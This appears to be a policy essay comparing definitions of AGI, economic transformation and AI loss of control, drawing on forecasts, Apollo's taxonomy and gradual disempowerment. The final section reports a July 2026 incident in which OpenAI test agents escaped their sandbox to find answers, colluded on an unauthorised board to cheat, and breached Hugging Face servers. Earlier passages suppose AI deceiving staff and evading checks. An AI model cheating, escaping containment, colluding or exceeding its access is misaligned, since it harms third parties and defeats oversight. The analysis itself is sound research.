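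Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities because they too expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both potential and bottlenecks seriously. For example, if clinical trials would delay AI-discovered drugs, they would look for ways to speed up testing.

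They have also made recursive self-improvement a research priority. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually, but they wanted early warning in case they were wrong. They pointed out that a definition of AGI would not provide it, because AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

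Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar result from Epoch in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from the paper's technique, but these results are early and use only one technique for comparison.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores had recently improved about twice as fast as before. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, but with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper against AGI as a goal, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence.

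These findings are compatible, because AI can make researchers much faster by writing their code while remaining poor at finding new ideas unaided. METR's estimate also concerns benchmark scores, and Kapoor and colleagues already accept that these are rising rapidly. But the estimate still challenges their position, because institutions have less time to adapt if progress doubles in speed, even if people do all the creative work.

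### Monitoring without a single threshold

An authority that took this view would monitor how people use AI, what goes wrong, how quickly important sectors adopt it, and how well they could withstand a failure, rather than wait for AGI. Much of this information does not exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor find that strikingly little is known about how attackers actually use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports. They support mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. To measure adoption, they would count hours of use and separate high-stakes uses from trivial ones. To build resilience, they would have experts use AI to attack the systems of hospitals and power grids and find weaknesses before attackers do.

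British authorities have acted without a formal threshold. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned in May 2026 that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled human practitioner. They introduced no new rules, but told financial firms to improve how they fix software flaws, oversee suppliers and recover from attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such measures, but they also claim that policymakers learn nothing when AI reaches a capability level. This case undermines that claim, because the authorities acted because AI had overtaken skilled people at a particular task.

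Resilience also needs many agencies to act at once, with money that a legislature has to approve. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, and they have yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support. Without a threshold, the agencies have no clear deadline for acting.

### The need for a line that can be checked

Critics can reply that law cannot rely on matters of degree alone, because companies and courts have to know whether a duty applies. The parties to a contract or treaty also need a test that they all accept.

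The normal-technology position is compatible with this reply because it already relies on many small thresholds, such as the preset limit for a circuit breaker and the definition of an incident for a reporting duty. Bommasani was the lead author of a California report that led to the first American laws on frontier AI, and he co-wrote a proposal to divide foundation models into two tiers under the EU's AI Act. A contract can often use a date instead of a threshold, as OpenAI and Microsoft now do for the payments between them.

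Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attaching sweeping consequences to a single threshold. They consider a government measure more "extraordinary", and so in need of stronger justification, if it acts before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A reporting duty passed by a legislature does little of this, but a ban on a type of model does at least the first two, even if a legislature passes it.

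Narayanan and Kapoor also ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop. Would they ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit where researchers can travel? The question is fair, but a similar one applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They cautiously favour releasing open models, accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and tell policymakers to be ready to change course, but they do not specify what evidence should cause the change. Since nobody can recall an open model, a government would need to decide what evidence would be enough before the release.

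### Gradual change and failed recovery

Even if AI changes society gradually, there can be a point after which recovery fails. Suppose an electricity company has 100 employees who can run the grid by hand, and needs 30 of them to get through an emergency. AI does the work well, so ten leave each year and nobody replaces them. In the eighth year the number falls from 30 to 20. Nothing looks unusual, but the company can no longer safely switch the AI off. If it has also stopped training people, it may not be able to rebuild the skill in time. Something similar could happen to a whole society, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

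Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example too. They deny that AI development has a critical point, whereas the company reached its limit through staffing decisions. Their policy of resilience would have kept 30 people on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also combines resilience with a threshold. It proposes preparing society to recover from more incidents, and to survive a shutdown of critical infrastructure if one were needed to contain an AI system. This kind of threshold depends on how prepared society is as well as on what AI can do.

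They have to contest the claim that AI could defeat all the checks at once. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, predicted in 2025 that AI would begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. It expected the resulting models to be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. In the hospital, such a system could deceive the pharmacist and the nurse and also alter the dose limit.

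*AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection, that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Electricity also spread slowly, but it could not search for ways around its safeguards, as an AI system might. The essay still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defences must keep pace with attackers. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly but expects AI agents to improve abruptly once their working environment offers enough reliable ways to check results. It proposes to withdraw this claim if the data show smooth improvement, so part of the disagreement is testable.

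Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done minor work reliably, so a dangerous system would fail early and lose its permissions. This argument is convincing for a system that misunderstands its instructions, but it fails for one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop cooperating. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. But if tests cannot distinguish a cooperative model from one that is waiting for power, years of good behaviour in minor jobs would be weak evidence that the checks will work in major ones.

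## Whether the definitions pick out the same moment

Capability, economic effect and loss of control can, in principle, arrive separately. A company could keep a very capable system to itself and still be able to switch it off, so there would be capability without much economic effect or loss of control. If the three always arrived together, nobody would have to choose between them, because an authority could measure whichever was easiest and infer the other two. Published definitions, forecasts and the AI models of late 2026 give some idea of how often they arrive separately in practice.

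### One claim, six standards

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, groups definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. There are five families, plus a position that refuses to set any threshold. Aguilera Briones grades one example of each as low, partial or high on five criteria:

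- Test: competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- Breadth: it fixes a wide range of abilities in advance, or requires the system to cope with unfamiliar conditions.
- Autonomy: it makes clear whether the system must set its own goals.
- Comparison: it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
- Stability: the same rule would give comparable results years later.

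Aguilera Briones does not add up the grades. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rule.

The test case is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed this claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

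| What the definition counts | Example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on a set of tasks | Popular claims that AI beats most people | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of paid work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
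| Position on a scale | *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Profile of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning skills | Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No threshold | Critics of the concept | Low | – | – | – | – | Declines to answer |

The claim satisfies only one family of definitions. It uses the same comparison as Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult, but fails their test because they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, and the models they tested could not store long-term memories. The claim also fails Chollet's standard, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI competition solved only 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

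Someone who believes the claim can reply that the strict definitions set the threshold in the wrong place, since a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do hardly needs an adult's memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument about which definition to adopt, a question that more test results would not settle.

The study has major limitations, and Aguilera Briones concedes most of them. One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, gave the grades and composed the claim. Nobody has checked whether other people would give the same grades, or tried the method on a claim someone else chose. Regrouping the definitions didn't change the result, but Aguilera Briones designed the new groups too. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because a claim about output on selected tasks was always most likely to meet a definition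 based on such output.

The grades are meant to settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger early protection could reasonably tolerate false alarms, so an authority that wanted a warning might prefer a definition with poor grades.

Four of the five families measure capability in some form, and none is based on control. Aguilera Briones set aside companies' safety thresholds and contractual triggers, and asked only whether each definition is clear about the role of autonomy. The study is therefore better evidence of disagreement among capability definitions than of disagreement between definitions based on capability, economic effect and control.

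### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and transformation as successive stages. In their account, a capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps before laboratory tests can establish it. Deployment follows when the capability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

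Two people can therefore appear to disagree when both are right. An AI researcher might predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so a gap of fifteen years would be short by comparison. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but some uses, such as finding a recipe, do little to change how an economy works.

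The sequence sorts predictions but doesn't show how long the gaps between stages will be. The RAND study reviews other people's work, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. If so, the stages could follow one another within months, and capability would be a much better guide to economic effects than it was for electricity.

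Loss of control has no fixed place in this sequence. A model could copy itself off its developer's computers before its release. People could also lose control long after deployment, once they depended on a system too heavily to switch it off. An authority could therefore know which stage AI has reached without knowing whether people can still stop it.

### The gap between 2047 and 2116

The best-known survey of AI researchers seems to put capability and economic effect nearly 70 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the forecasts of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023, before today's models existed. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116.

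Both dates in the survey are forecasts of capability. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and full automation meant only that machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply. This wording does not support Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The main difference in the definitions is that one refers to tasks and the other to occupations.

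That difference should not add 69 years. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what caused it. They suggest several possible explanations:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
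- Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder.
- Some respondents may have included physical work only when they thought about occupations.
- Some may have predicted adoption despite the instruction.

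The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave full automation an even chance within 122 years. Even the form of the question about tasks made a large difference in 2023. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

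Other questions in the survey are more useful for estimating how long effects might take to follow capability. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance after 30 years. So they expected a delay of years or a few decades rather than most of a century. But higher output or fewer jobs could take longer to appear than faster technological progress.

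### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), uses a much more detailed milestone for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The milestone is met once more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

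The superforecasters' date matches the one from 2023 only by coincidence. The older milestone was harder to meet in that it included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people.

The new dates also assume that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.5 × 0.8). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which interpolation puts at about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

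The same survey also suggests that transformation could come before AGI. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be greater. Together, these give a 35% chance of an effect on the scale that defines transformative AI. Yet the experts' forecasts imply only about a 20% chance (25% of 80%) that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but the answers are consistent if experts think AI could transform society while still failing at some office jobs.

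Experts' forecasts of AI capability may be too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel predicted a score of 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after the survey closed.

Forecasters can predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge AI's social effects. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

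### Model cars and automated programmers

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, had a median date of June 2033 for the first general AI system in late 2025. By April 2026 it had moved to August 2032, according to a listing stored by Longterm Wiki. These dates are much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the milestone is also much narrower. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that uses the same criteria, lists four tests for a single system:

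- It passes as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it.
- It assembles a complicated model car, given suitable robotic equipment.
- It averages at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

None of the four tests requires months of work for an employer, so a system could pass them all and still fall well short of METR's definition, which includes projects of that length. Conversely, a system that did every office job perfectly but could not control a robot would fail the tests. The question can resolve on a credible statement from the developer that the system meets these criteria, but Brockman's remark that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI would not be enough.

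Metaculus also has a question about "weak" AGI, which sets easier tests. One requires a system to score at the 75th percentile of students on a school-leavers' mathematics exam after training on fewer than ten such exams. In October 2024, the Metaculus community expected a system to pass the weaker tests by April 2028.

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones closer to AI research itself. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No engineer has to lose a job for AI to meet this definition. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. A more demanding milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, must at least match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

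In a later update, the AI Futures Project gives a simple way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo guesses that AI already doubles the speed of programmers at AI companies, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The added speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months at his estimate of five months per doubling. The result depends heavily on the estimate of present speed, which is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff that may exaggerate the gain.

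The project's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. If a government slowed development, the milestones could therefore arrive later without proving the forecasts wrong.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
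| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, April 2026 | One system passes four tests, one with a robot | August 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | AI company would keep AI over all its human programmers | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 |

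The dates span almost 90 years, even though every milestone in the table is a capability. Some milestones include a price or a condition about commercial sale, but none requires the economy to change. A legislator who read that "AGI" was due in 2032 or 2050 would need to read the full question behind each date before using it.

### Questions about control

Forecasters have usually asked about control as a risk, not as a dated milestone. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that researchers would solve the "control problem" before weak AGI arrived. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* uses the term to cover both giving AI suitable aims and other approaches, such as restricting what it can do. The forecast is relevant if AI crosses the threshold when nobody can show that control would hold, because these users were almost certain that weak AGI would arrive before anyone could show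 this. But the control problem could remain unsolved for years without anybody losing control of a system.

Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Another group, asked about AI causing such an outcome by any route, gave a median of 5%, even though that should be at least as likely, so the wording seems to have affected this answer too. Someone who expected people to lose control of AI without a catastrophe could have answered 0%, so the 10% figure isn't an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

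The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, moved closer to the consequences of losing control. It covers deaths on a global scale, smaller harms, cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Several of these harms could happen without any loss of control, because a terrorist could cause them with a model he fully controlled.

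Kokotajlo proposed in 2020 that forecasters predict the point of no return, but his project now forecasts when AI will reach certain capabilities. Capabilities are easier to define, and they may well be a cause of lost control. But even if we knew that AI would replace programmers in 2028, we would not know whether people would be able to stop it in 2029.

### The models of late 2026

Benchmark scores and real work give different impressions of how capable the latest models are. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on its test of reasoning across many disciplines. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. Few people could answer questions in so many fields, so the later score is strong evidence of AGI for anyone who defines it by output on difficult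 tasks.

The same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

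Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, so its test cannot show how models would do in most occupations. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so one clear failure is enough to show that it has not been met. Models also struggled with simple perceptual tasks earlier in the year. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, even though models beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions.

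The employment evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

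MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes workforce disruption as already here, with young workers affected first. That may be right, but a fall in hiring for one age group is far short of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

There is no public evidence that people have permanently lost control of any leading model. The July 2026 incident with an OpenAI agent may count as a temporary loss, depending on how severe and lasting a loss has to be.

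| Basis | Version of the threshold | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks | Crossed |
| Capability | Beats strong professionals at nearly all tasks in every non-physical occupation | Not crossed |
| Economic and social effects | Has caused change comparable to the industrial revolution | Not crossed |
| Economic and social effects | Would cause such change if widely deployed | Disputed |
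| Loss of control | People have lost control, with no clear way to regain it | Not crossed, on public evidence |
| Loss of control | Nobody has shown that control would hold | Crossed |

The two capability verdicts differ because the loose version lets models make up for failures with successes elsewhere, and the strict one does not. A higher score on Humanity's Last Exam would not change the strict verdict, but better work on open-ended projects might.

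The dispute about potential economic effects is partly the same disagreement. Someone impressed by the exam score may think today's models would transform the economy if every firm used them well, while someone who trusts Epoch's test may think firms would soon run into the models' limits. Employment figures cannot settle this, because most jobs would remain whether the models were weak or employers were slow to adopt them.

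The two versions of the control definition lead to different verdicts because one requires evidence that people have lost control, while the other requires evidence that they would keep it. Better models could make it harder to show that people would keep control, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software may also find them in its own safeguards.

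## How much must go wrong before control counts as lost

The leading definitions of loss of control disagree on how capable the AI must be, whether people must lose oversight or control, how much harm must follow, and how hard recovery must be. This makes it hard to judge whether people have already lost control of an AI system, even briefly.

### Six definitions compared

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted control of a general-purpose AI system as lost only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". If people knew how to stop a system but would have to switch off a country's data centres to do it, control would count as lost under the 2026 wording but not under the 2025 wording, because there would still be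 a clear path to regaining it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code's list of possible sources of this risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The definition's wording would normally mean that people lose all three abilities, but a regulator could also apply it to a model that people can shut down but not direct.

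The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities by scientists from companies, governments and universities. Its 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drops the mention of AGI and adds cases in which people passively give up control. A RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as a failure of oversight that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

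| Definition | AI covered | What people lose | Harm required | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | General-purpose | Control | None stated | No clear path |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose | Control | None stated, but the chapter covers only particularly severe cases | Extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose | The ability to direct, modify or shut down reliably | None in the definition | May be easy |
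| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Advanced, "such as AGI" | Control | None stated | No clear path |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Advanced | Control, even if they give it up passively | None stated | No clear path |
| Somani and colleagues | Autonomous and general-purpose | Oversight | Potentially catastrophic | Not mentioned |

All six exclude the student's self-spreading program, but none gives a measurable level of capability. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers expect loss of control only once AI is more intelligent than people, while Stuart Russell requires a "sufficiently capable machine". Russell's wording is hard to use as a test because the surest sign that a machine is capable enough is that people have lost control of it.

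Oversight means knowing what a system is doing, while control means being able to change what it does. If a prison guard falls asleep in front of the cameras, the prison has lost oversight, but the locks still work. The RAND definition can therefore cover a system that anyone could have shut down at any time, if nobody knew there was a reason to.

A more severe loss of control is also not always harder to recover from. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that even an irrecoverable loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe. Conversely, people might regain control within a day of an event that killed thousands.

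### Apollo's three grades

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025 to make the concept of loss of control usable for governments. Stix and colleagues first looked for a definition in other industries. The term can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, or somebody losing a radioactive source in the nuclear industry. Neither definition helps much with a system that may act on its own, so they turned to the disasters that AI researchers describe.

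They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for scenarios with a detailed chain of causes. Forty of these scenarios fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the EU Code's and that of the 2025 international report. Of those 40, 12 had outcomes concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The rest are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of manipulation.

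Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to halt the harmful process it has already started. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

Both axes use economic cost as a proxy, scored as 100 × log(cost) / log(550 trillion), with the cost in dollars. Scores range from 0 for an event that costs $1 to 100 for one that costs $550 trillion. Because the scale is logarithmic, an event that costs about $23 million scores 50, and doubling any cost adds only about two points.

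Two boundaries divide the graph into three grades:

- A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. It costs less than $1.4 billion, which corresponds to a score of 62.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None is a deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover deviations, or anything AI had done by the time they wrote.

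### What the cost figure does to the result

That inference is weak. People tend to write scenarios about disasters, so the lack of minor incidents in the literature is little evidence about whether minor incidents involve a loss of control. The scenarios do not determine the boundary either. The cheapest of the 12 costs $30 billion, more than 20 times the boundary, so any boundary below $30 billion would have sorted them in the same way.

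The $1.4 billion figure is based on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which used several thresholds for an event of national importance. Stix and colleagues chose the highest, $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, and adjusted it for inflation. The threshold for floods and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, or about $140 million after the same adjustment. An AI system's attack on a power grid that caused $500 million of damage would be nationally important by the US government's standard for such attacks, but only a deviation in Apollo's taxonomy.

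The scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately from severity, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost for both. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and all 12 lie on a diagonal line. They accept that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough in these cases.

The boundary would also misclassify other cases. Suppose an agent copies itself across the internet and nobody can ever remove it, but all it does is waste $50 million of computing time. It would count as a deviation, even though people had permanently lost control of it. A faulty AI system that halted a country's payments for a day and cost $5 billion would be far above the boundary, even if an engineer had fixed it by the evening. Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers could measure severity by health or wellbeing instead. That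 would capture suffering that costs little money, but it would still measure harm rather than control.

### The state of vulnerability

Nobody can measure the total damage until it has occurred, so Apollo also describes an earlier condition, a "state of vulnerability". According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, society is in this state once at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could obtain for itself, enough abilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment, in which the system pursues aims nobody intended, or an ordinary malfunction.

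Society could reach this state in two ways. People might give a capable system broad access to something critical, such as a power grid, for the short-term gains. Or the system might exploit security flaws to gain access nobody meant it to have.

Apollo describes loss of control as "suspended" if no disaster has happened yet, and compares each change to a system or its uses to another roll of the dice. If each change had a hypothetical 1% chance of triggering a disaster, independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster after 100 changes would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Better safeguards could reduce the risk from each change over time, but even a small risk adds up if developers keep changing their systems. Apollo therefore recommends delaying the state of vulnerability for as long as possible by restricting where developers deploy capable systems, which tools the systems can use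 and what they may do with those tools.

A threshold at the state of vulnerability would resemble the "defeatable control" reading, under which the threshold is met once AI could override people. It would give much earlier warning than a cost figure, but an authority could not apply it yet. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on which abilities would let a system cause loss of control, or how strong those abilities must be.

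### Losing influence to obedient systems

Apollo's taxonomy leaves out the possibility that people lose influence slowly while every AI system follows instructions. Stix and colleagues considered this process too uncertain for their method. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors named it in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarizes it as AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

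In a hypothetical case, a government raises most of its money by taxing wages, so it has good reason to keep workers healthy and educated and to take strikes seriously. AI then takes over most of the work, and the government taxes a few AI companies instead. Workers can still vote, but a strike no longer worries anyone, and ministers increasingly follow AI advice that they cannot check. Every AI system would still obey a shutdown command. The economy may even have grown throughout, in which case a measure based on economic cost would show no harm.

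The definitions treat this case differently. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called it "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets passive loss aside in a footnote and focuses on systems that actively undermine control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes it as a type of accidental loss, for which it recommends automatic circuit breakers. These suit runaway trading systems better than gradual disempowerment, which may never produce the sudden change needed to trip them.

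People have handed decisions to markets and bureaucracies for centuries, and a sceptic could object that nobody calls that a loss of control. One way to distinguish such cases from a loss of control is to ask how hard it would be to take the decisions back. A ministry that uses AI to forecast its budget can return to human forecasters if it still employs some. If training new ones would take ten years, regaining control would be extremely costly, and without the footnote the 2026 international definition would cover the case.

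*Signals in the Noise* (2026) finds that researchers have recently moved away from treating loss of control as a single event and now include losses that build up through drift and dependency. Nobody can date such a loss, so an authority would have to check periodically whether people could still take back what they had delegated.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test was supposed to measure how well the agents could exploit software flaws, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they tried to find the answers online instead. They reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories.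 An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI never intended to release it and had turned off some safeguards to measure its full abilities.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. The account of the company's safeguards and response therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

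Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents only after an alert on 19 July, and they began shutting down the tests. On 23 July they reported that they had stopped all work with that family of models, but they then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

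| Definition | Was control lost? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | There was a clear way to regain control, although for days nobody knew to use it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Regaining control meant rebuilding systems, but was not extremely costly |
| EU Code, if losing one ability is enough | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
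| EU Code, if people must lose all three | No | OpenAI could still shut the agents down |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | No | There was a clear way to regain control |
| Somani and colleagues | Probably | Oversight failed, though people could dispute whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic |
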